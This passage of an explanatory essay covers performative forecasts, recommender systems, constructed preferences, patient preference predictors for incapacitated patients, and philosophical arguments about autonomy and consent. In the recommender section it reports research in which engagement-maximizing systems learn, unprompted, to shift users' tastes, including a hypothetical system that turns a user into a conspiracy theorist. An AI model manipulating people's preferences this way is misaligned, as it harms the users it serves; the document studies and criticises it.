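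This proves that a correct forecast exists, but a forecaster may be unable to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster would have to know *R*, including how far people will believe the forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct forecast may not exist unless it relies on a very narrow class of data. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites the view that people's reactions are so rarely continuous that the theorem hardly ever applies. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* argues that the theorem is the wrong tool, because Simon's proof depends on ideas about society rather than on mathematics.

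Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gives an example without continuity, in which an event is one percentage point more likely than the forecast if the forecast is 50 percent or less, and one point less likely if the forecast is higher. No single forecast is correct, but a forecaster who picks at random between 50 percent and very slightly more will be right on average. Perdomo proves that a computer can efficiently find random forecasts of this kind however abruptly people react.

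However, these forecasts can be useless. In the example, they give almost no indication of whether the event will happen, and their average squared error is about 0.25, the worst any forecast could do. A forecaster who published 0 or 100 percent would have an error of only 0.01, because the forecast itself would make the outcome nearly certain. A forecaster judged only on accuracy would therefore do best by pushing events to an extreme.

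### Two correct forecasts for one vote

A population can also have more than one correct forecast. Suppose that 20 percent of voters always support a measure, 20 percent always oppose it, and 60 percent vote with whichever side the forecast puts ahead:

| Published support | How the 60 percent vote | Actual support |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | For | 80% |
| 60% | For | 80% |
| 45% | Against | 20% |
| 20% | Against | 20% |

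A forecast of either 80 percent or 20 percent would come true if published, so whoever publishes the forecast picks the outcome. The publisher also ends up with a perfect record, because testing the counting claim against a full vote would find either forecast accurate.

The reaction in this example jumps at 50 percent, so the 1954 theorem does not apply to it. But a continuous reaction could also allow more than one correct forecast. If the 60 percent switched sides gradually as the forecast rose from 40 to 60 percent, forecasts of 20 and 80 percent would still be correct, and so would a forecast of 50 percent.

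Making a forecast and keeping it secret would not reveal what these voters really want, because the 60 percent want to vote with the majority, and without a public forecast their votes depend on what they happen to expect of each other. Palacio-Vera calls such people trackers, with a bank run as a typical case, and finds that if everyone is a tracker and believes the forecast, a correct public forecast can be possible even when a correct private one is not.

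The example assumes that the 60 percent all see the forecast, believe it, and care more about siding with the majority than about the measure itself, while the other 40 percent ignore it. It also assumes that there is only one forecast, or several that name the same winner.

Some of these assumptions can be relaxed. If half of the 60 percent ignored the forecast and split evenly, the correct forecasts would be 65 and 35 percent. The followers can also be a small minority. If 45 percent were committed to each side and only 10 percent followed the forecast, a forecast of either 55 or 45 percent would come true. This works only if neither committed group has a majority. If 52 percent always supported the measure, it would pass whatever the forecast.

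There is some evidence that real voters follow majorities. *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls* reports a survey experiment in which people were more likely to vote for a party after learning that it was gaining in the polls (the bandwagon effect). It found no sign of the opposite, the underdog effect. However, Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues note in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* that researchers disagree about the strength of both effects. In a close race, a few percent of voters following a forecast would be enough to change the result, though none of this suggests that 60 percent would follow one.

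### Learning and steering

An election forecast is a single number that everyone sees. A digital platform makes separate predictions about millions of people, and each prediction can influence the person it concerns. In 2020, Juan Carlos Perdomo and colleagues extended the theory to such cases, under the name performative prediction.

Let *θ* be a new predictive model, *φ* the model now in use, and *D*(*θ*) the data that people generate once *θ* is in use. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data stay the same whichever model a company chooses. Here, the error that matters is the error of *θ* on *D*(*θ*), which has two parts:

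error of *θ* on *D*(*θ*) = error of *θ* on *D*(*φ*) + [error of *θ* on *D*(*θ*) − error of *θ* on *D*(*φ*)]

A company can reduce the first part by learning (fitting people's present behaviour better) and the part in brackets by steering (changing their behaviour so that it is easier to predict). If the canteen had an app that put each customer's predicted dish at the top of the screen, the app could become more accurate by learning Ruth's habits, or by showing her the burger first every day until she stopped scrolling down to the soup.

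Companies usually deal with changing behaviour by retraining their models on new data. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if people do not react too strongly and certain mathematical conditions hold. A stable model is the best one for the data it has itself produced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber, because the data give the company no reason to doubt the model, even if a different model would have done better once people had reacted to it.

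How far a company can steer people depends on its power over them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a randomized experiment that used a browser extension and found that consistently moving the top search result down could distort its traffic by up to 66 percent. They also describe a simple economic model in which a monopoly has the most power to steer, while two companies offering identical services have none. Clicks are not preferences, but a search company that inferred preferences from clicks would partly be measuring the effects of its own ranking.

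### Recommenders that shift preferences

The effect on preferences themselves is harder to study, so Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated it in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. Their artificial users all began with similar tastes and chose items using a version of the logit formula. Over time, the users' tastes drifted towards ones they expected the recommender to satisfy better. Users with certain tastes chose more predictably, which made them easier to keep engaged.

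One recommender maximized immediate engagement, and another maximized engagement over the long term. The researchers also trained an adjusted version of each. These earned extra credit for items that suited the users' original tastes, and for items that suited the tastes the users would have developed if they had seen a random selection. The table shows the average total value of the items users chose, judged in three ways:

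| Tastes used to judge the items | Immediate | Long-term | Immediate, adjusted | Long-term, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users' tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Users' original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Tastes after random items | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender pleased its users most, but only because it had changed their tastes. Judged by their original tastes, the items it recommended had slightly negative value. The adjusted long-term recommender got about 30 percent less engagement but did far better by the other two standards.

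Carroll and colleagues deliberately designed the simulation so that shifting users' tastes would increase engagement, so their results are weak evidence of how much real recommenders shift tastes. But the long-term recommender's only goal was engagement, and it learned to change its users without being instructed to. This problem is separate from the gap between engagement and what users value, because a platform could measure its users' current preferences perfectly and still be satisfying preferences that it had produced.

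It is also unclear what such a system should aim for instead. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he came to believe them. He rates seeing them at −100 the first time and +100 each time after that. Over three or more rounds, a system that maximizes the total of the ratings he gives at the time will do best by turning him into a conspiracy theorist.

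Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences would prevent this, but if he already believed in conspiracies when the system arrived, it would keep showing them to him. We cannot tell from the numbers whether to go by his earlier or later preferences. If the system had instead led him to exercise, which he dreaded at first but came to love, many people would favor the later ones. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible goals for such a system, and each either allowed some undesirable influence or was so cautious that the system would often do nothing.

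Chatbots may create a similar loop. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes how language models learn from people's preferences and influence them, so that people hear their own opinions repeated back and become surer of them. The paper acknowledges that influence is not necessarily harmful or irreversible.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences. If *d*ₜ is the shift in period *t*, the limits are

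*d*ₜ ≤ *δ*_max in every period, and *d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*_T ≤ *B* in total

Suppose the canteen app measures shifts in Ruth's preferences by the change in the probability that she buys a burger, and it may change that probability by at most 2 percentage points a week and 10 points a year. It could then lower the probability from 90 percent to 80 percent over five weeks, but no further that year. It is hard to separate the app's influence from changes that would have happened anyway. The limits would also slow changes that Ruth would welcome.

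### Preferences that people construct

In these examples, a prediction changes preferences that people already have. A more radical claim is that some preferences do not exist until people choose. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, note that behaviour often causes preferences. Someone may take up running because a friend needs company, and only then begin to like it.

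The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published some of the best-known evidence in 1971, from experiments on gambling. Suppose Omar can have one of two raffle tickets. Ticket A gives him a 90 percent chance of $10, and ticket B gives him a 10 percent chance of $90, so each is worth $9 on average. He chooses A. But when asked for the lowest price he would accept for each ticket, he says $8 for A and $15 for B, which implies that he prefers B.

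Lichtenstein and Slovic found many such reversals, then found them again among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott ran experiments to discredit the finding but confirmed it instead. A common explanation is that people focus on the size of the prize when they name a price and on the chance of winning when they choose. On this view, Omar constructs his ranking of the tickets when someone asks, rather than recalling a stored one, and the way they ask affects the ranking. This does not apply to every preference, since Omar would surely prefer $10 to $5 however anyone asked.

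### Hayek and Buchanan

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945) that no single mind could collect the knowledge needed to plan an economy, because it consists of scattered facts about "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipping agent, for example, knows which ship is half empty this week. Prices let people use such knowledge without gathering it in one place. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without having to know why.

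This argument depends on where knowledge is held, so better technology could weaken it. Companies now record millions of local facts that no planner in 1945 could have collected. But some of the relevant knowledge appears only when people have to make a choice. Omar may never have considered how much he would pay for soup until the canteen raises the price to $5 and he walks to the cafe next door instead.

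James Buchanan, another economist, went further in a short note called "Order Defined in the Process of Its Emergence" (1982). He argued that the order of a market, including who ends up with what, does not exist apart from the trading that produces it. He thought that people's choosing generates the utility function that economists may later describe them as having maximized. Since people do not know what they will choose until they are in the process, he concluded that an omniscient designer could not know either, unless people lacked free will. If he is right, a machine cannot find out what a population wants and then skip the process, because those wants do not exist beforehand.

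### Hard and transformative choices

Buchanan's claim is most plausible for large decisions. *AI-assisted rational decision-making* (Villiger, 2026) describes someone choosing between becoming a physician and becoming a philosopher. She might find that neither career is better, but they are not equally good either. If they were equal, a slightly higher salary for physicians should settle the matter, but it may not. The philosopher Ruth Chang calls such options "on a par", which makes the choice hard.

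According to Chang, a person can settle a hard choice by committing to one of the options. The student might decide to be someone who takes responsibility for other people's health, which would give her a new reason to prefer medicine. Villiger points out that a machine could easily misread the result. If someone commits to tennis over an equally attractive sport and plays it every week, the record looks the same as if they had always preferred tennis.

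Other choices are hard because people cannot know what an option will be like. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches people something they could not have learned otherwise and changes what they care about. Her best-known example is becoming a parent. Villiger notes that other people's past choices are a poor guide, because those people did not know what parenthood would be like either when they chose it.

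A model could instead learn from how satisfied parents are, and use someone's messages or the number of baby videos she watches to predict how satisfied she would be as a parent. Villiger objects that this prediction would still not be based on her own values. The link between watching the videos and enjoying parenthood would have to come from other people, because she has never been a parent. This is a good reason to doubt the prediction, but not to reject it if it proves accurate, since doctors also rely on evidence from other patients when they predict that a drug will relieve someone's pain.

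### Could a model predict the construction too?

One reply to all these arguments is that constructing a preference is a process like any other, so a good enough model could predict it. Lichtenstein and Slovic could predict which way most reversals would go. The reply also exposes a gap in Buchanan's argument, because even if people do not know what they will choose, someone else might. Predictability does not rule out freedom in any ordinary sense either. Ruth's colleagues can usually guess what she will have for lunch, and she is still free to order something else.

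A model could predict that Omar will favour raffle ticket A when he chooses and B when he names a price, but those predictions would not show which ticket he prefers. To get a single ranking, someone would have to decide which question counts, just as someone would have to decide the order in which residents learn the facts about a driving charge.

Timing also matters with commitment. Suppose a model correctly predicts in May that the student will commit to medicine in June. If a university enrolled her in May because of the prediction, it would be acting on a preference she did not yet have, and she might then never form it.

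Villiger considers a model that could also predict how a transformative choice would change someone's values. Suppose it correctly predicts that a woman will be glad of her choice whether or not she has a child. That prediction is useful, but to choose, she still has to decide how much weight to give her present values and those of each person she might become. Villiger argues that this is a question about what ought to matter, and that no amount of data can settle it.

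So Buchanan was probably wrong that nobody could predict such preferences, but right that some of them do not exist in advance. For these, even a perfect model could only forecast what someone will want under certain conditions, and one of those conditions may be whether she hears the forecast. If the student trusts the model enough, she may commit to medicine or philosophy depending on which it predicts. Either prediction would come true, as in the town where 60 percent follow the forecast, so the model's accuracy would not be evidence that it had identified what she wanted.

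## Predicting the wishes of patients who cannot speak

When patients are unconscious or too confused to make a decision about their treatment, somebody else must decide for them, often by trying to work out what they would have wanted. Since at least 2007, medical ethicists have discussed whether a computer should help by using data about other people. This is the most developed debate about using population data in place of a person's own decision, and researchers have tested some of the methods.

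### Substituted judgment

Suppose Omar is in a coma after a severe stroke and then develops pneumonia. Antibiotics could cure the pneumonia but would not wake him. If he has written an advance directive, a document setting out which treatments he would accept if he could no longer decide, his doctors can follow it. Otherwise, they usually turn to a surrogate, such as his sister, who decides on his behalf.

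Under the standard of substituted judgment, Omar's sister should choose what he would choose if he could, even if she would want something else for herself. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and an ethical claim that others ought to act on the answer. A predictor can help only with the factual question. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) points out that this question matters most when no treatment is clearly best medically. Whether a longer life with a severe disability is worth having depends on the patient's values.

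### How accurately relatives predict

Researchers cannot ask an unconscious patient whether a relative guessed correctly, so they put imaginary situations to people who can still make decisions. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarise 16 such studies, which put 151 scenarios to 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the people who would decide for them. In one scenario, the patient has spent months in a coma after a stroke, depends on a breathing machine and is unlikely to wake. Patients said whether they would want doctors to try to revive them if their heart stopped, and surrogates separately predicted their answers. Overall, surrogates predicted correctly about 68 percent of the time.

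Surrogates chosen by the patients did no better than next of kin, and in several studies doctors did worse than either. Shalowitz and colleagues also report that discussing treatment beforehand did not make surrogates more accurate, but the evidence is mixed. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review, includes a 1994 study in which surrogates who had discussed treatment with the patient predicted considerably better. The median accuracy in that review was 71 percent.

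Relatives also tend to be overconfident. Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, analysed the answers of 667 people aged 50 or over in Switzerland whose partners had completed the same questionnaire. More than 80 percent thought they knew their partner's end-of-life wishes rather well or very well. On three questions about medical treatment, they averaged 1.9 correct answers.

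A figure such as 68 percent is hard to interpret without knowing how many patients gave the more common answer. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 pairs considered whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke. Surrogates were right 96 percent of the time, but 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so always guessing "yes" would have been right 97.5 percent of the time. Researchers allow for this with a statistic called kappa:

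κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The surrogates also predicted "yes" 195 times. If they had distributed those predictions at random, they would have agreed with the patients 95.1 percent of the time (0.975 × 0.975 + 0.025 × 0.025). Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is therefore only about 0.18. The surrogates identified one of the five patients who did not want the drug. In a second scenario, they identified two of the 19 patients who wanted a procedure to remove the clot instead of the drug.

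### Predictors based on other people

If relatives mostly give the common answer, a computer programmed to give it might do as well. Shalowitz and colleagues tested this with a simple rule based on American opinion surveys. The rule predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1 percent chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise does not. It was right in 78.5 percent of cases, compared with 78.4 percent for surrogates in the same scenarios. Both figures are above 68 percent, probably because the scenarios the researchers could use for the comparison were easier than the rest.

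The relatives' personal knowledge gave them no advantage in overall accuracy over the rule, which makes the same prediction for every patient in a given condition. It could still have helped particular patients. Suppose 80 of 100 patients would refuse a treatment and 20 would want it. A rule that always predicts refusal is right about the 80 and wrong about the 20. Relatives who are right about 64 of the 80 and 16 of the 20 are also right about 80 patients, including most of those who want the treatment. In the two stroke scenarios, though, the relatives identified only three of the 24 patients who gave the less common answer.

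In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more detailed version, the Patient Preference Predictor. Researchers would ask many people which treatments they would want in various conditions, and record characteristics such as age and sex. A computer would find which characteristics went with which preferences. A doctor could then enter Omar's condition and characteristics and learn, for example, that 90 percent of similar people would refuse antibiotics. His sister would usually still decide, using the prediction as one piece of evidence.

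### A test on 1,811 people

In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke and colleagues (2025) built the first predictor of this kind to use machine learning. They used data on 1,811 people from the Swiss part of a large European survey of older adults, and predicted whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped. One model used demographic facts, another used information a hospital would probably have on file, and a third used more personal information. They repeatedly trained each model on four-fifths of the people and tested it on the remaining fifth.

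The Code & Cure podcast episode *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones* reports that the third model's data included how often people prayed, how lonely they were and how much it mattered to them not to be a burden. It also gives approximate results for the demographic model and for the predictions made by the partners of about 800 participants.

To judge these results, we need to know how many people wanted resuscitation. Analyses of slightly different groups from the same Swiss survey put the share at 58.6 percent (*Older adults' medical preferences for the end of life*), 63.3 percent (Meier and colleagues) and 65.2 percent (*Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences*). Always guessing "yes" would be right equally often:

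| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Partners | About 58% |
| Always guessing "yes" | About 59% to 65% |
| Demographic model | Above 60% |
| Best model | 70.6% |

All three models beat the partners, but the partners were easy to beat. Many answered that they did not know, and if the researchers counted these answers as errors, the partners would have scored better by guessing. The best model made about 29 errors per 100 people, while always guessing "yes" would have made between 35 and 41. That is an improvement, but it is still a lot of errors for decisions about life and death. According to Code & Cure, demographic facts such as age and sex were the strongest predictors, ahead of people's values and medical histories.

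A prediction counted as correct in this test if it matched the person's answer on a questionnaire. Meier and colleagues report that the questionnaire asked people whether they would want resuscitation in their current state of health. Their answers are stated preferences, and many people had formed them without knowing an important fact. When a 70-year-old's heart stops outside a hospital in Switzerland, the chance of surviving until discharge after resuscitation is at most 25 percent. *Overestimation of Survival Rates* reports that only 9.3 percent of respondents knew this, and that they were 18 percentage points more likely not to want resuscitation than otherwise similar people who didn't. This doesn't prove that telling the others would change their minds, but a predictor could match every questionnaire and still be wrong about some people's reflective preferences.

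Testing predictions on real patients would be difficult too. Earp and colleagues note that patients who die cannot confirm what they wanted, and that illness may have changed the preferences of those who recover. They suggest asking people who are likely to lose the ability to decide soon about their preferences, and comparing the answers with predictions made from earlier data. These people's situation would at least be closer to that of patients who can no longer decide.

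### Statistics and reasons

Suppose 90 percent of men like Omar would refuse antibiotics, and a predictor correctly concludes from this that he would too. Some critics think acting on this prediction would still fail to respect him, because his reasons might be his religion or his memories of a dying parent, while the prediction rests on other people's answers. According to *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), the philosophers Stephen John and Nathaniel Sharadin also object that a machine cannot appreciate the reasons and values behind a patient's preferences.

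Sharadin compares the problem with one in law. If 90 of the 100 people in a stadium got in without paying, most people would think it wrong to convict any one of the 100 on that fact alone. He argues that anyone troubled by such a conviction should be troubled by the predictor too. But a court that lacks proper evidence can acquit, whereas Omar's doctors have no neutral option. They must either give him antibiotics or withhold them, and statistics may be the best evidence they have.

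In 2022, E. J. Jardas, David Wasserman and David Wendler replied to these critics that respect for autonomy, a person's control over their own life, gives no reason to reject a predictor. Earp and colleagues make a similar point with the example of a grandfather who would not want treatment in a coma if his chance of full recovery were below 25 percent. They argue that a family that wants to respect his wishes is better off knowing this, even if nobody knows his reasons.

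Part of the disagreement is about what autonomy means. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, distinguishes autonomy as sovereignty, which requires patients to form and express their own decisions, from autonomy as authenticity, which requires decisions to fit patients' preferences. Neither a computer nor a relative can give an unconscious patient sovereignty. If authenticity is what matters, the more accurate of the two is better. The objection about reasons therefore does not favour relatives unless they understand the patient's reasons, and their modest accuracy suggests that they often don't.

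A predictor could still be useful to people who accept the objection. When nobody knows a patient's wishes, doctors and relatives commonly decide according to the patient's best interests. Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement* that predictors could make these decisions faster, more accurate and more consistent, even if using impersonal data for substituted judgment is wrong. The prediction would then be evidence about what is likely to be good for Omar, and nobody would have to treat it as his own decision.

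In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, researchers interviewed 26 people with experience as surrogates, and 21 supported using a predictor. The other five said they would not use one because they had decided according to the patient's best interests. A common view was that surrogates, rather than the patient's preferences, should determine how decisions are made. This view conflicts with substituted judgment, and a more accurate predictor would make the conflict harder to avoid, because surrogates could less often say they did not know what the patient wanted. Some also feared hospitals would use predictors to deny people expensive care.

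### Predictors based on the patient's own words

In 2024, Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised predictor to answer the complaint about impersonal data. Developers would fine-tune, or further train, an existing language model on material about one patient, such as emails, blog posts and earlier treatment decisions. Doctors could then describe the patient's condition and have the model predict what the patient would choose. Earp and colleagues also consider the view that a prediction should rest on information the patient would accept as relevant to their preferences. Omar might well accept his own emails as relevant but reject the opinions of other men his age.

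In their 2026 review, Earp and colleagues say they have not yet finished a prototype. They are encouraged by the digital twins of Park and colleagues, and suggest that about 85 percent accuracy on medical questions would be much better than most surrogates achieve. But the twins' 85 percent is normalised accuracy, unlike the surrogates' 68 percent, so the real gap may be small or non-existent.

A more direct test had weaker results. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues had GPT-4 predict people's treatment choices from a sample of their other choices. It was right 53 percent of the time after seeing five choices and 64 percent after seeing ten, and further examples made little difference. The higher figure is close to the usual accuracy of surrogates. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so newer models may do better.

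Personal data can also mislead. Earp and colleagues acknowledge that people often present an idealised version of themselves on social media, but add that people may do the same when discussing their future care with a doctor or their family. They want patients to choose in advance which data a predictor may use. For patients who left no instructions, a surrogate could give permission, or the developers could use only public material.

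### Unhelpful or unnecessary

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that a personalised predictor (P4) fails whether or not the patient has left relevant evidence. She imagines Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash and would be completely paralysed if she survived. Suppose Alice had messaged a friend a month earlier that she could think of nothing worse than such a life. The predictor is then unnecessary, because her family could read the message. They would also see that she wrote it recently, to someone she trusted, during a serious conversation, and fine-tuning discards this context.

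If Alice never wrote anything relevant, the predictor is unhelpful. It will still produce an answer, but the answer will be based on patterns in the text of millions of other people, so the original objection applies again. It may also mislead her family, who have no reliable way to tell whether the answer came from Alice's messages, especially if the model imitates her style.

Marchegiani thinks that in the most realistic case, the evidence conflicts. Alice might have spent years repeating her church's teaching that withdrawing life support is a sin, then begun to doubt it in private conversations with a friend. A fine-tuned model would tend to reproduce the view she had expressed most often, even if she no longer held it. Marchegiani therefore proposes a Patient Preference Retriever, which would search Alice's messages and show her family the relevant ones word for word, with their dates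 and sources, so that they could see both the old statements and the recent doubts.

An example from Earp and colleagues supports her case. To show that a predictor could give reasons, they imagine one that cites a 1990 email in which a man wrote that he would never want to be kept alive if he could not communicate. The email contains all the useful evidence in this example, and a search could find it.

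The argument is weaker when the evidence consists of many small clues. Suppose Omar never wrote about life support, but sent hundreds of messages about hating hospitals, valuing his independence and caring for his mother after her stroke. No single message shows what he would want, and his sister might not know how to interpret them all together. A model might combine the clues better than she could. Marchegiani could reply that the model would be relying on how other people with similar attitudes choose. But almost any inference about one person draws on knowledge of others. Omar's sister would be relying on it too if she reasoned that people who hate depending on others tend to refuse life support.

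Retrieval also has drawbacks. Marchegiani accepts that showing the messages themselves exposes more private information, perhaps including an affair or a secret loss of faith, and that mixed evidence may leave the family undecided. Her proposal also leaves the interpretation to relatives and doctors, whose predictions are often wrong. Researchers could compare surrogates who receive only the messages with surrogates who also receive a model's prediction, and see which group's answers more often match what people say they want.

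### Planning ahead

A predictor might also discourage people from thinking about death. Daus (2025), in *Personalized patient preference predictors, being-towards-death and human autonomy*, argues that autonomy is valuable partly because it leads people to work out which of their preferences matter most. Drawing on existentialist philosophy, he says thinking about death helps them do this by reminding them that their lives are finite. If Omar expects a computer to predict his wishes, he may never consider them, and his sister may not have to think as hard about what mattered to him.

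This would be a loss even if the prediction were right, but it is unclear how large. Many people already avoid the subject and would not have reflected on it even without a predictor. Earp and colleagues also stress that the responsibility can be very distressing for surrogates, who may be relieved to have some help. Daus's argument is strongest for people who would otherwise have planned ahead, and it does not apply to a patient who has no one to decide for them.

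Funer and Hempeler, in *From Inferring Preferences to Enabling Choice* (2026), argue that developers should put more effort into helping people write advance directives. A directive records a decision that the patient made and wanted others to follow, while even an accurate prediction is an inference from data. Marchegiani describes a similar view held by Annoni, that respecting patients' autonomy requires following preferences they expressed through an act of self-determination. By this standard, even a revealing private message may not be enough, because a person can express a feeling without deciding anything.

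But directives have been disappointing in practice. Many people never write one, and those who do cannot foresee every situation. Earp and colleagues cite a review that found no evidence that planning ahead influenced end-of-life decisions or made patients more likely to receive the care they wanted. This is a good reason to look for something better, and to keep a predictor for people who have left no instructions.

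The two approaches can work together. Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style have suggested using a personalised predictor to draft a directive, which the person could correct and approve while they were still able to. Omar might read that he would not want antibiotics if he were in a coma, realise that he disagrees, and correct the draft. But he might also approve it without much thought. In the Swedish experiments on choice blindness, many people accepted and defended political answers they had never given. A safer system would have him answer the most important questions before it showed him any predictions.

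### When the patient can answer

The case for using a predictor when a patient cannot choose depends on how it compares with the alternatives. A computer that is right 70 percent of the time may be worth consulting if relatives are right 60 percent of the time, or if there are no relatives. There is some evidence that predictors can match or beat surrogates in hypothetical scenarios. It is uncertain how well they would perform for real patients, and whether they would serve people with unusual wishes as well as everyone else.

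If Omar is awake, his doctors can explain his condition and ask him what he wants, so they don't have to choose between his sister's guess and a computer's. The tests count people's own answers as correct, so a computer guessing those answers better than a partner does is no evidence that it knows what a person wants better than that person does.

Substituted judgment can give a different result from asking the patient. Earp and colleagues consider a patient who needs a drug but would have refused it because of an extreme fear of needles. They think that once he is unconscious, doctors should be guided by his deeper values and give him the drug intravenously. While he is awake and able to decide, doctors must generally respect his refusal, even if they accept that it is irrational. They can try to calm him or offer the drug in another form, but predicting that he would later be glad of the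 injection does not permit them to give it.

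## Why a correct prediction is not a person's choice

An unconscious patient cannot answer questions, but most adults can. Suppose a machine predicted a competent adult's choices correctly and acted on the predictions without asking. Consider two cases:

- Ruth is meeting a friend at a restaurant. Before she opens the menu, an app on her phone orders her a burger. She would have ordered the same burger.
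- Priya's partner, Tiago, is working abroad and sends her a message asking her to marry him. Before she sees it, a program on her phone replies "yes". She would have given the same answer.

Both women get the outcome they would have chosen, but Ruth might be mildly annoyed, or even pleased, while Priya would probably be horrified. Anyone who argues against acting without asking should explain what is wrong in Priya's case and why it seems so much worse than Ruth's.

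### Mill's best-judge argument

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society should let adults run their own lives as long as they do not harm others. One of his reasons was that people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than outsiders do, so outsiders who interfere will usually get it wrong. The argument can be set out like this:

1. Whoever can best judge what is good for a person should make the decisions that mainly affect that person.
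2. Each adult is the best judge of what is good for him or her.
3. Therefore, adults should make the decisions that mainly affect them.

Mill compared adults with officials and neighbours who knew little about them. His claim that adults judge best for themselves is weaker when the comparison is with a machine that has years of records of what Ruth ate and how she felt afterwards. The burger app does exactly as well for her as she would have, and saves her some effort. If another app chose dinners that were better for her than the ones she chose, Mill's argument would support letting that app order.

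Mill had another reason, which does not depend on people judging well. He thought that people develop judgment and self-control by making choices, much as they develop muscles by using them. This is a good reason to let Priya think about the proposal herself, because working out whether she wants to spend her life with Tiago may prepare her for doing so. Ordering a two-hundredth burger would do little to develop Ruth's judgment, so this is a poor reason to make her do it.

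It is also doubtful that the best judge should always decide. *Identity Threat* discusses Ursula, who is choosing where to study, and Tina, who is better at such choices. Ursula may admit that Tina would choose more wisely but still deny that this entitles Tina to guide her choice. If Ursula is right, her authority over the decision does not come from her skill at making it, and a machine could not gain that authority by being more skilled.

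### A predicted yes

A person who consents to something changes what other people may do. If Omar lends Ruth his bicycle, she may ride it away, which would otherwise be theft. In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, Enoch (2017) describes consent as a power that normally has to be exercised to have this effect. Similarly, a runner does not get a medal because she would have won a race she never entered. Applied to Priya, the argument is:

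1. Nobody may accept a marriage proposal on Priya's behalf unless she has authorised it.
2. Authorising something is an act, such as saying yes or signing a form.
3. A prediction that Priya would do something is not the same as her doing it.
4. Therefore, the program had no authority to reply.

Accepting a proposal means making a promise, and Priya has not made one. Even if Tiago has learned that she would say yes, she could change her mind the next morning without breaking her word.

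The equivalent argument about dinner is weaker, because people often do small things for each other without permission. Enoch gives the example of gently touching a sleeping train passenger to wake them at the last stop. A friend who reached the restaurant early might order Ruth's usual burger, and most people would think this was fine because she would have agreed.

A correct prediction that someone would say yes also doesn't show that they would be happy not to be asked. Enoch cites an example from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil, in which a colleague would gladly lend you a book if you asked but would resent your taking it without asking. Priya may feel the same about the proposal. The program correctly predicted her answer to Tiago, but it should also have predicted her answer to "May I reply for you?"

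### A will that settles the matter

The app's designers might say that it respects Ruth, since it orders what she wants because she wants it. Groll (2012) argues in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will* that someone can give a person what he wants for that reason and still be disrespectful. In his example, Bob needs a feeding tube after a stroke, but he understands the risks and benefits of the operation and refuses it. His doctor weighs his refusal against the medical benefits, concludes that he is better off without the operation, and tells him that she has decided against it because he does not want it. Bob gets his way, but he can fairly object that the decision was not hers to make.

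Suppose the doctor gives the operation 8 points for its medical benefits and takes off 10 because Bob does not want it. The total is −2, so she does not operate. If the benefits had been worth 12 points, she would have operated. Groll calls Bob's will "substantially decisive" here, because it outweighs everything else. He thinks it should be "structurally decisive", which means that it settles the matter and makes the doctor's calculation irrelevant. His view leads to this argument:

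1. Competent adults have authority over decisions that mainly concern their own good.
2. Respecting that authority means treating their decisions as final, rather than weighing them against other considerations.
3. An app that treats Ruth's predicted choice as evidence of what is good for her is only weighing it.
4. Therefore, the app fails to respect Ruth even when it orders what she would have ordered.

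Ruth has not decided anything yet, so the app has no decision to treat as final, even though its designers could program it to follow its prediction whatever the effect on her health. Groll makes a similar point about Bob, whose doctor could not avoid the charge of paternalism by operating before Bob knew he needed an operation.

Groll himself doubts that people have authority over everything that concerns their own good. He compares two employers who ban trans fats from the company cafeteria, both purely for their employees' benefit. Eleanor's employees unanimously oppose the ban. Zella's employees ask for it, and she agrees because they persuade her that the ban would be good for them. Zella does not treat their request as settling the matter, but she seems to do nothing wrong.

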